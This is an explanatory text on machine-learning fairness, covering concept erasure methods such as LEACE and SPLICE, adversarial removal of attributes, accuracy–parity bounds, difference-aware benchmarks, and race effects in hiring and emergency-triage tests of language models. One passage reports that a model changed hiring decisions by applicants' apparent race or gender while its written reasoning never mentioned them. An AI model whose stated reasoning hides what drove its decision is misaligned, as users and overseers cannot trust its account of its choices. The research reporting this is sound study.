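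A designer who has already decided what share of a group difference to keep can apply that decision using the reserved numbers in Creager and colleagues' code. The company that predicts ratings wants to keep 1 of the 4 points between men and women. It could keep b₁ and multiply its effect on the rating by a quarter, which would give men an average of 8.5 and women 7.5. The company has to get the quarter from its causal diagram and its view of which routes are fair, because it can't be learned from the code. The company would also be using sex openly in its predictions, which brings legal risks.

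Another option is to protect a critical feature from the adversary. In the disease example, someone who knows only whether people were exposed can guess their group correctly 75 percent of the time. Suppose the designer gives the adversary the exposure records along with the representation. The encoder can no longer hurt the adversary by hiding exposure, because the adversary has it anyway. It can only remove whatever else in the representation would help to identify the group. If training succeeds, the representation satisfies

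Z ⊥ A ∣ exposure,

which means that, among people with the same exposure, the representation reveals nothing about their group. This is the representation's version of conditional statistical parity, and it has the same weaknesses. If the exposure records are less complete for one group, for example, the method treats that error as legitimate too.

The designer must therefore decide which features are acceptable for each decision, and check how well the data measure them. A hospital could protect exposure when it diagnoses the disease, while a health insurer using the same data might decide that workers in dangerous jobs should not pay more. Images require an extra step because they have no column for the critical feature. For example, radiologists would have to measure breast density in the training images before a designer could protect it in a model that detects cancer.

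## How can an attribute be removed from a model that is already trained?

Training an encoder to hide or separate a sensitive attribute takes data, computing power and control over the model. A hospital that downloads a large image model may find it easier to leave the model unchanged and edit the representations it produces to remove the attribute, which is called *concept erasure*. The hospital runs a sample of images through the model, records each patient's attribute, and uses the resulting representations and the attributes to calculate a single transformation. It then applies that transformation to every new representation before passing it to a classifier, and does not need to know the new patients' attributes.

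### What linear guardedness means

Most erasure methods aim to stop linear classifiers, which predict an attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. A representation X has *linear guardedness* for an attribute A if no linear classifier can predict A from X with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. Convex losses include the error measures of linear and logistic regression.

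Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this is equivalent to a much simpler condition:

Cov(X, A) = 0.

If there are two groups, p is the share of people in group 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average representations, then

Cov(X, A) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when both groups have the same average representation. In that case, any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. Under a convex loss, scores that vary around a shared average cannot do better than a constant guess of that average. If the average representations differ, a classifier can beat the constant guess by adding a small weight along the direction of the difference.

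The guarantee is limited because groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart, as with the prototypes described earlier. Suppose a representation is a single number that equals 1 for everyone in group a. In group b, it equals 2 for 90 percent of people and −8 for the rest, so both groups average 1. The number would not help logistic regression predict a person's group, but a rule that checks whether it is exactly 1 would always identify the group correctly.

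### The smallest change that works

Replacing every representation with zeros would achieve linear guardedness and make the model useless. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. W *whitens* the data, rescaling and mixing the numbers so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. P picks out the part of the whitened data that covaries with the attribute. LEACE removes that part and then reverses the whitening. For an attribute with two groups, it removes only one direction from a representation that may have hundreds of dimensions.

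Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between the numbers in a representation to change them less. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only x₁ covaries with the attribute. Setting x₁ to zero would remove the covariance, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂, which reduces the average squared change to 0.36.

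### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE takes no account of what the representation is for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLICE (some later papers call it SPLINCE), multiplies the representation by a matrix M for which

M · Cov(X, A) = 0 and M · Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y).

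The first equation erases the attribute, and the second preserves the covariance with the task label Y. SPLICE uses the matrix that satisfies both equations and changes the representations least on average.

Suppose a representation consists of two whitened numbers with mean zero, whose covariance is (1, 0) with the attribute and (1, 1) with the task. LEACE sets the first number to zero, which changes the covariance with the task to (0, 1). SPLICE multiplies the representation by a matrix whose rows are both (0, 1), which reduces the covariance with the attribute to zero and leaves the covariance with the task unchanged.

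| | Any person | Person at (2, 1) | Person at (−2, 1) | Covariance with attribute | Covariance with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (x₁, x₂) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LEACE | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SPLICE | (x₂, x₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

SPLICE keeps the covariance by copying x₂ into the space x₁ occupied. The two people in the table are indistinguishable after either edit, so SPLICE has not recovered any of the information x₁ contained about the task.

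This can distort the representation badly when the attribute and the task point in similar directions. If the covariance with the task were (1, 0.1), SPLICE would have to turn (x₁, x₂) into (10x₂, x₂). The average squared change would be 101, versus 1 for LEACE. If the two directions were identical, no matrix could meet both requirements. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge the risk of distortion and report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a language model.

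### When the choice of eraser makes no difference

Holstege and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits the value of their method. If two erasers remove the same directions, a developer who then fits a new linear classifier to the edited representations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) will get the same predictions with either eraser. The theorem applies to LEACE and SPLICE because they remove the same directions.

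The two-number example shows why. After LEACE, a classifier can only score people by some multiple of x₂, say wx₂. After SPLICE, it can produce the same score with any two weights that add up to w. Both methods allow the same scores, so the best one is the same too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked this on chest X-rays and found that linear classifiers refitted after the two methods differed by at most 0.009.

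The choice between LEACE and SPLICE does matter in two situations. One is refitting a classifier with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. To score people by 2x₂ after LEACE, the classifier needs a weight of 2, which gives a penalty of 4. After SPLICE, it can put a weight of 1 on each of the two numbers, for a penalty of 2, so regularization limits its reliance on x₂ less.

The other option is to keep the old classifier. This is usual with language models, because retraining even their last layer often takes more data or computing power than a developer has. A classifier that scores people by x₁ + x₂ will then give x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLICE.

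### Occupations and pronouns

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labeled with each person's gender and occupation. They erased gender from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and applied an occupation classifier to the edited representations. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent and the difference rose to 15.8 points. Linear guardedness equalizes average scores across all men and all women, but a classifier can still treat men and women in the same occupation differently.

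Holstege and colleagues used the same biographies to predict who was a professor. They varied how strongly being a professor was associated with being male in the training data, then tested the classifiers on data where the two were unrelated. As the association grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy. They refitted the classifier with regularization, and their theorem implies that the advantage comes from this regularization.

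Separating the attribute from the task before erasing it may help more. Pont and Garth (2026) did this with several existing erasure methods in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, while a similar amount of information about the attribute remained.

Holstege and colleagues gave language models unfinished sentences about people in various occupations and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Some occupation words, such as "plumber", are linked to a gender only by stereotype, while others, such as "waitress", specify gender by definition. The researchers tried to erase the stereotypical information and keep the factual information. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in stereotypical or factual maleness multiplied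 the odds of "he". A factor of 1 means no influence.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly overcorrected. SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE, but still changed it. The factual influence grew by more than half in the two older models and shrank by about 30 percent in the newest one. Preserving a covariance does not guarantee that an unchanged classifier will behave as before.

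In another test, the models had to identify which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For example, a mechanic gives a clerk a present after "he" or "she" wins the lottery, and the pronoun refers to the mechanic. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three Llama models, especially when the pronoun went against the stereotype.

### What remains after erasure

He and colleagues explain why an erased attribute can still show up among people with the same outcome. They studied chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 percent of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one.

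Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. The average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, and one way to get them is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube:

| | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |
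| No collapsed lung | −0.77 | 0 |

After the removal, a collapsed lung with a tube looks to the model much like a healthy lung without one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, any linearly guarded representation that keeps linear information about the task also reveals the attribute among people with the same task label.

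In their data, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect a tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. They propose a variant that removes only the directions that reveal a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, the linear version of Z ⊥ A ∣ Y. Its AUC was 0.865 for collapsed lungs and 0.767 for the attacker, so it diagnosed collapsed lungs much better than LEACE did and hid the tube just as well.

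The variant leaves in whatever the diagnosis reveals about the attribute, including any label bias. The evidence is also limited, because only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. On celebrity photographs, where most pairs of traits were more weakly associated, the overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger problem for every linear eraser. After LEACE, linear attackers could hardly detect the erased trait in new celebrity photographs, with average AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a four-point example where a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE.

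Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) are more optimistic in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method edits the representation in many small steps to remove nonlinear as well as linear dependence on the attribute. It preserved more useful information than earlier methods for the same degree of erasure, and did better still on more capable models, whose representations separate different factors more.

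### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

A language model that screens job applicants may infer race and gender from names, pronouns or other clues in a resume. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real resumes from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest Black or white, male or female applicants. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and this instruction worked when the prompt contained little else.

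It stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical applicants then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

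The models' explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the internal representations of four models whose weights are public. For each layer, they used a separate set of invented scenarios to:

1. calculate the average representation of text about Black people and of text about white people;
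2. take the difference between the averages, rescaled to a length of 1, as the direction u;
3. find the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction.

During hiring decisions, they moved every representation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the averages lie at 2 and 4, every representation ends up at 3. They did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every word at every layer. A simpler version that set the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

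The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. Before the edit, the models had favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The race direction was calculated from other text, so the edit seems to have affected a general representation of race that the models use for different clues.

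The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 and 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. The tests covered only two races and two genders and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. The edit has no guarantee like LEACE's, and it requires access to a model's internals, so employers who use a closed model through a website or programming interface cannot apply it themselves.

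### When a model should respond to group differences

A hiring tool rarely has a good reason to consider race, but a general assistant sometimes has to distinguish between groups. The American military draft has applied only to men, and a store that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognize such differences *difference awareness*. They found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks by treating all groups the same.

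The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are *descriptive* and ask about facts, such as the law. The other four are *normative* and depend on values, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more Black Americans. People can reasonably reject the official answers to the normative questions, and the researchers advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept.

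Each model gets two scores. *DiffAware* is the share of questions requiring a distinction for which the model picks the correct group. *CtxtAware* is lower when the model also distinguishes in questions that do not require it. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its DiffAware score is 60 percent, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200) = 75 percent. Guessing gives about 33 percent on both.

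GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored nearly perfectly on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 75 percent on DiffAware or CtxtAware. Among the ten models tested, more capable ones scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, after such an instruction, that neither sex was.

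Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models often recognize the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They asked models to decide whether the situation justified treating groups differently before answering. On the four normative sets, this gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, including some with much newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. The result suggests that the models already had the knowledge they needed. But Wang, Phan and colleagues found that prompts that encourage distinctions can also make models draw them where they should not, so a higher DiffAware score alone does not prove better judgment.

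These results are a reason to limit erasure to particular tasks. An assistant with its race and gender directions erased might screen resumes more fairly but give worse answers about discrimination law. Karvonen and Marks used a general exam to measure how much their edit harmed performance, and that exam would probably not reveal this problem.

### One word in an emergency record

Emergency departments use a five-level urgency scale to decide which patients see a doctor first. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) described each of 120 real emergency cases in versions that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. They then compared the urgency levels that five language models assigned to these versions.

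Changing the word "White" to "Black" changed the urgency level in 6.2 to 10.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes were probably random, because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, but most of the observed changes gave the Black patient more urgent care. With Llama, the Black version was more urgent in 99 comparisons and the White version in 11. Subtracting the changes in one direction from those in the other leaves a net shift in about 3 to 7 percent of comparisons.

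The shift did not reflect useful medical information, as far as the data can show. In the 60 cases with urgency levels in hospital records, the models matched those levels about equally well for both versions. The recorded levels could themselves contain label bias. Still, a model that moves Black patients up the queue because of one word makes other patients wait longer, with no evidence that the order is better.

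The study then had five copies of a model discuss each case as a team before making a joint decision. It tried four patterns of discussion with each of the five models. All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent care on average. Deleting every mention of race from the material used for the final decision changed the average gap by at most about 0.02 levels. By that stage, the copies' urgency levels and test orders already reflected race and acted as proxies for it. Telling each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

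Removing race before any team member read the case made the versions identical, which eliminated the gap, and accuracy hardly changed. But race appeared in these descriptions only as a single word, and a real hospital record may also contain proxies for it, such as the patient's name and address.

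## Does removing sensitive information make predictions fairer, and what does it cost?

Methods that hide a sensitive attribute are meant to treat groups equally without losing much accuracy. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, arithmetic limits how well they can do both.

### The price of parity

Suppose 30 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b have an illness. If a representation contains no information about group membership, any model that uses only that representation flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. A model that flags 40 percent of each group must wrongly flag at least 10 of every 100 people in group a and miss at least 10 ill people among every 100 members of group b. A model that flags 30 percent of each could make no errors in group a, but it would miss at least 20 ill people among every 100 members of group b.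 Whatever share the model flags, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for every possible model. With base rates p_a and p_b,

Err_a + Err_b ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

To see why, let q be the share of each group that the model flags. In group a, q can differ from the share who are ill, p_a, only if the model makes errors, so Err_a is at least |q − p_a|, and likewise Err_b is at least |q − p_b|. These two distances add up to at least the gap between the base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more, which is 10 points here. Approximate parity lowers the limit. If the shares flagged may differ by 5 points, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 points instead of 20.

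The bound does not limit the overall error rate, which depends on the size of the groups. If group b is 5 percent of the population, a model that flags 30 percent of everyone could be wrong about only 1 percent of people while missing two fifths of the ill people in group b. The bound also treats missed illnesses and false alarms as equally bad, and it defines errors by the recorded labels. It does not apply to equalized odds, which a perfect model satisfies whatever the base rates are.

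Nor does it measure how much accuracy a developer gives up, because an ordinary model may already make more errors than the minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on census data in which 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women had high incomes. Parity therefore requires error rates that add up to at least 19.7 points, but those of the ordinary network already added up to 27.5. They then trained the network against an adversary, with increasing weight on hiding sex:

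| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in error rates | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

The first 15.7 points of improvement in parity lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and the last 0.4 points lowered it by another 3.5. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding the group can equalize error rates if nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups and the outcomes contain little noise. They think the data here did not meet both conditions.

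### Hiding the group among people with the same outcome

Parity also conflicts with other kinds of fairness. In the example with base rates of 30 and 50 percent, the best possible model that flags 40 percent of each group identifies every ill person in group a but only 80 percent of ill people in group b. The weaker requirement, Z ⊥ A ∣ Y, makes Z independent of group only among people with the same outcome, so the model can flag more people in the group with more illness.

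Parikh and colleagues compared the two requirements on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive cases from one group to widen the gap in base rates. Here are the results for Dutch census data and for detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) on X-rays. The attacker's AUC measures how well a new model can recover the group from the representation.

| Data and requirement | AUC for the task | Attacker's AUC | Difference in positive predictions | Difference in error rates | Calibration gap |
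|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 30 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Census, Z ⊥ A | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1 point | 31 points | 44 points |
| Census, Z ⊥ A ∣ Y | 0.89 | 0.68 | 27 points | 3 points | 23 points |
| Edema, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 15 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| Edema, Z ⊥ A | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
| Edema, Z ⊥ A ∣ Y | 0.83 | 0.60 | 5 points | 2 points | 7 points |

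On the census data, full independence greatly reduced predictive performance, while the weaker requirement slightly reduced the difference in error rates and barely affected performance. Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer full independence. Removal worked better on the X-ray data. Both versions cut the difference in error rates by at least half, and AUC fell by only 0.01, although calibration got worse. But an attacker could still predict patients' sex better than by guessing, so the information was only partly removed.

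They also suggest that ordinary models often contain more group information than they need. On data about credit in Taiwan, the weaker requirement lowered the attacker's AUC from 0.63 to 0.54 and left the model's own AUC at 0.75. Removing this excess may act as regularization and stop a model from relying on accidental patterns. They think some earlier studies may have found benefits because those studies' methods removed only part of the information.

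The weaker requirement can still remove information a doctor needs. Suppose 20 percent of ill patients in group a and 60 percent of those in group b have a severe form of the disease. A representation that makes ill patients from the two groups look alike has to make some severe cases in group b look mild, or some mild cases in group a look severe.

### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless

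Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero when base rates are equal, but removing sensitive information can still destroy useful information if the disease looks different in each group. A 2025 theorem by Jones and colleagues also covers this case. It again separates disease features (X_D, such as a lesion) from attribute features (X_A, such as the color of the surrounding skin), and defines two properties.

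Removal is *effective* if ordinary training would have produced a representation that reveals the attribute and the new representation does not. In the training data,

I(A; Z_ordinary) > I(A; Z_fair) = 0.

Removal is *harmless* if the new representation is as informative about the label as the whole image. In the test data,

I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_D, X_A).

The theorem assumes that ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. The argument then has three steps:

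1. If skin color adds nothing to what the lesion shows in the training data, an ordinary model ignores skin color, and there is nothing to remove. Removal can therefore be effective only if the attribute features do help in the training data.
2. A representation that hides the attribute cannot use the attribute features. If they help in the test data, the model loses that help. Removal can therefore be harmless only if they add nothing in the test data.
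3. If the training and test data come from the same population, the attribute features would have to help and add nothing at the same time, which is impossible.

The first step needs qualifying because an accurate representation reveals something about the group when base rates differ, as in the breast cancer example, even if the attribute features add nothing. The conclusion still holds, since hiding the group would also require hiding some of the diagnoses.

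Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data. With such a split, removing sensitive information can at best match the performance of a well-trained ordinary model. Removal may still help as regularization when a model has too little data to learn which features to ignore, but Jones and colleagues doubt that this is common with large models and datasets.

### What happened in 660 training runs

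To test the theorem, Jones and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of photographs of the back of the eye. Combining each collection with the attributes it records (age, sex, race or skin type) gave 11 pairs. They treated the original images as unbiased and then made three biased versions of each training set. Each version changed half of the ill patients in one group:

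- For a difference in presentation, they blurred the patients' images.
- For a difference in prevalence, they deleted the patients from the data.
- For a difference in annotation, they relabeled the patients as healthy.

They compared ordinary training, adversarial removal, and a version of adversarial removal that hides the group only among people with the same label. They ran each method from five random starts on every combination of the 11 pairs and four versions of the data, for a total of 660 training runs.

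When the training and test data were alike, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all 11 pairs. When models were trained on biased data and tested on the original kind, the main benefit of removal was higher accuracy for the group with blurred images when the attribute was easy to read from the image. Removal helped little when the bias was in prevalence or annotation. When the attribute was hard to read, removal lowered accuracy under all three kinds of bias, sometimes severely.

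This is probably because an easily detected attribute has its own features, which training can remove without removing information about the disease. If the signs of the attribute are faint, the adversary may push the encoder to discard features that also show the disease.

How well removal worked was fairly strongly correlated with how easily a classifier could read the attribute (Kendall's τ was 0.60 for one group and 0.56 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the six pairs with the most readable attributes all came from the chest X-ray collections, which are also much larger than the eye collection, so the amount of data may explain part of the pattern. Real bias is also more complicated than blurring half of the images, and researchers rarely have an unbiased test set, which, as Jones and colleagues point out, they could simply train on if they had one.

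### Is the information really gone?

Adversarial training can look successful when it has failed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained models on tweets to predict either the writer's mood or whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, an adversary tried to predict the writer's race (inferred mainly from dialect), gender or age, and ended up doing little better than a coin flip. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design as the adversary:

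| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy after ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

At each step of training, the encoder had learned to hide the sensitive information from one particular adversary. An attacker trained later can learn from a representation that no longer changes. Using a larger adversary, or several at once, removed more of the sensitive information but not all of it.

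Adversarial training sometimes hides sensitive information in a way that is easy to undo. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a classifier could not predict the sensitive attribute at all from an adversarially trained representation, but it succeeded once the researchers rescaled the representation's numbers to a standard range, a routine step that adds no information.

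Measuring an attacker's success by accuracy can also hide a leak. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to group a, and an attacker narrows the 100 members of group b down to a set of 280 people. Each person in that set is still more likely to belong to group a, so the attacker's most accurate answer is "group a" for everyone. That answer is 90 percent accurate, the same as a blind guess, but the attacker's AUC is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) found that improvements in hiding the attribute were very small when measured by AUC, and recommends using AUC.

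More recent methods have not solved the problem. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the attribute to remain predictable unless the encoder adds randomness, and tests eight methods on six datasets. Parikh and colleagues cite it as evidence that removal is surprisingly hard. In their own experiments, no method removed the attribute completely, and most well-known ones failed to remove it accurately. With the best method, the strongest of five new attackers still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular datasets.

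### Does a leak make predictions less fair?

People worry about leaks of group information because models that contain a lot of it sometimes treat groups unequally. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* studied a leading model for chest X-rays on five public datasets. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, its disparities were larger than those of radiologists, and its representations contained a lot of information about race. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images improved fairness and made race harder to detect. Neither result shows that the leak causes the unfairness, because a third factor, such as the quality of the training images, could affect both.

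Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested the connection more directly. They compared eight methods on two tasks: predicting mood from tweets in two English dialects, and predicting occupation from biographies of men and women. They measured fairness by the typical difference between groups in true positive rates. Four of the methods show the pattern:

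| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: difference | Tweets: attacker's accuracy | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: difference | Biographies: attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| Adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 points | 78.8% | 81.9% | 9.4 points | 88.6% |
| Mixing the groups' representations | 75.8% | 11.9 points | 54.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 points | 76.3% |
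| Aware model with balanced training | 76.2% | 9.9 points | 100% | 83.7% | 9.6 points | 100% |

The aware model receives the attribute as an input, so an attacker can always recover it. This model was the most accurate on both tasks and among the fairest. The method that hid the attribute best was less fair on the biographies than ordinary training. Across all methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and treating the groups equally was 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies.

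Those correlations come from only eight methods and two datasets, so their exact size means little. But the aware model shows that equal performance doesn't require removing sensitive information from the representation.

Several fairness methods improved accuracy on the tweets, which is consistent with the theorem of Jones and colleagues. In the training data, one dialect appeared mostly in happy tweets and the other mostly in sad ones. The test data did not have this pattern, so dialect was misleading and ignoring it could improve a model's predictions.

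Incomplete removal of sensitive information matters more when the developer does not control the final classifier, because a classifier that someone trains later may treat the groups unequally even if the first one did not.

### One representation, many tasks

Zemel and colleagues wanted companies to be able to use a fair representation for any task. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues object that researchers usually test a representation on the same task they used to train it. A developer could replace the entire representation with the model's final yes or no for each person without changing accuracy or fairness on that task, but the replacement would be nearly useless for anything else.

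The TransFair benchmark adds four new tasks to each of two datasets, one on work and income in California and one on hospital patients. The new tasks range from closely related to the training task to almost unrelated. For example, an encoder trained to predict income above $50,000 must also support predictions of income above $30,000 and of several other facts about people's earnings and work.

The five methods tested did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on the others. On the hospital data, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger differences in positive predictions between age groups than the original data did. That would be impossible if the representations were independent of age. The encoders had probably discarded the medical facts that the new task needed, so the classifier relied on the traces of age that remained.

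When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods directly on each new task, it balanced accuracy and fairness reasonably well, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. Training it to preserve the original data instead of predicting one outcome improved its results on distant tasks and worsened them on close ones. The benchmark measures only demographic parity, on two datasets, but it shows that a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

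### Levelling down

A method can also reach equality by serving a group worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and illustrate it with a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer:

| Policy | Black patients found | White patients found | Difference | Cancers missed |
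|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Lower threshold for Black patients | 75 | 80 | 5 | 45 |
| The same, with a higher threshold for white patients | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Higher threshold for white patients only | 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

The second policy finds the most cancers, but a developer who looks only at the difference between groups would prefer either of the last two. The third policy misses cancer in five more white patients than the second and helps no Black patients. Researchers often report the difference between groups as a single number, which hides such losses.

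This can happen without developers intending it. They usually ask for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness rule, and a missed cancer and a false alarm reduce accuracy equally. As in the earlier example of jobseekers, changing a prediction reduces expected accuracy only slightly when the risk is close to 50 percent, so the model can switch white patients near that level from "high" to "low" with little loss. Finding more cancers among Black patients may require flagging people with a 20 percent risk, which lowers expected accuracy by 60 points for each of them. The most accurate way to equalize the groups is therefore to do some of both.

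Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn and found that it equalized the rates for men and women by raising one and lowering the other. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for images narrowed the difference in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

They object to levelling down, by which they mean losses to the better-served group that help nobody. If a hospital has a fixed number of scans, giving more of them to Black patients means giving fewer to white patients, but this isn't levelling down because the Black patients benefit. Instead of levelling down, they propose setting a minimum, such as finding at least 75 percent of cancers in every group. The hospital then has to accept more false alarms, and someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

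### What if the labels are unjust?

All these losses matter only if the recorded outcome is worth predicting. In the earlier case, 30 percent of each group is ill, but doctors miss two thirds of the cases in group a and record only 10 percent of that group as ill. A model that correctly identified who was ill would flag 30 percent of each group. Measured against the records, it would be wrong about 20 percent of group a and nobody in group b. These error rates add up to 20 percentage points, exactly the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows under parity, but all of the errors are in the records rather than in the model's predictions.

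This is a good reply to anyone who rejects parity because it lowers accuracy on biased records. Jones and colleagues make the related point that a random split puts the same bias into the training and test data, so the model that best reproduces the bias may score highest.

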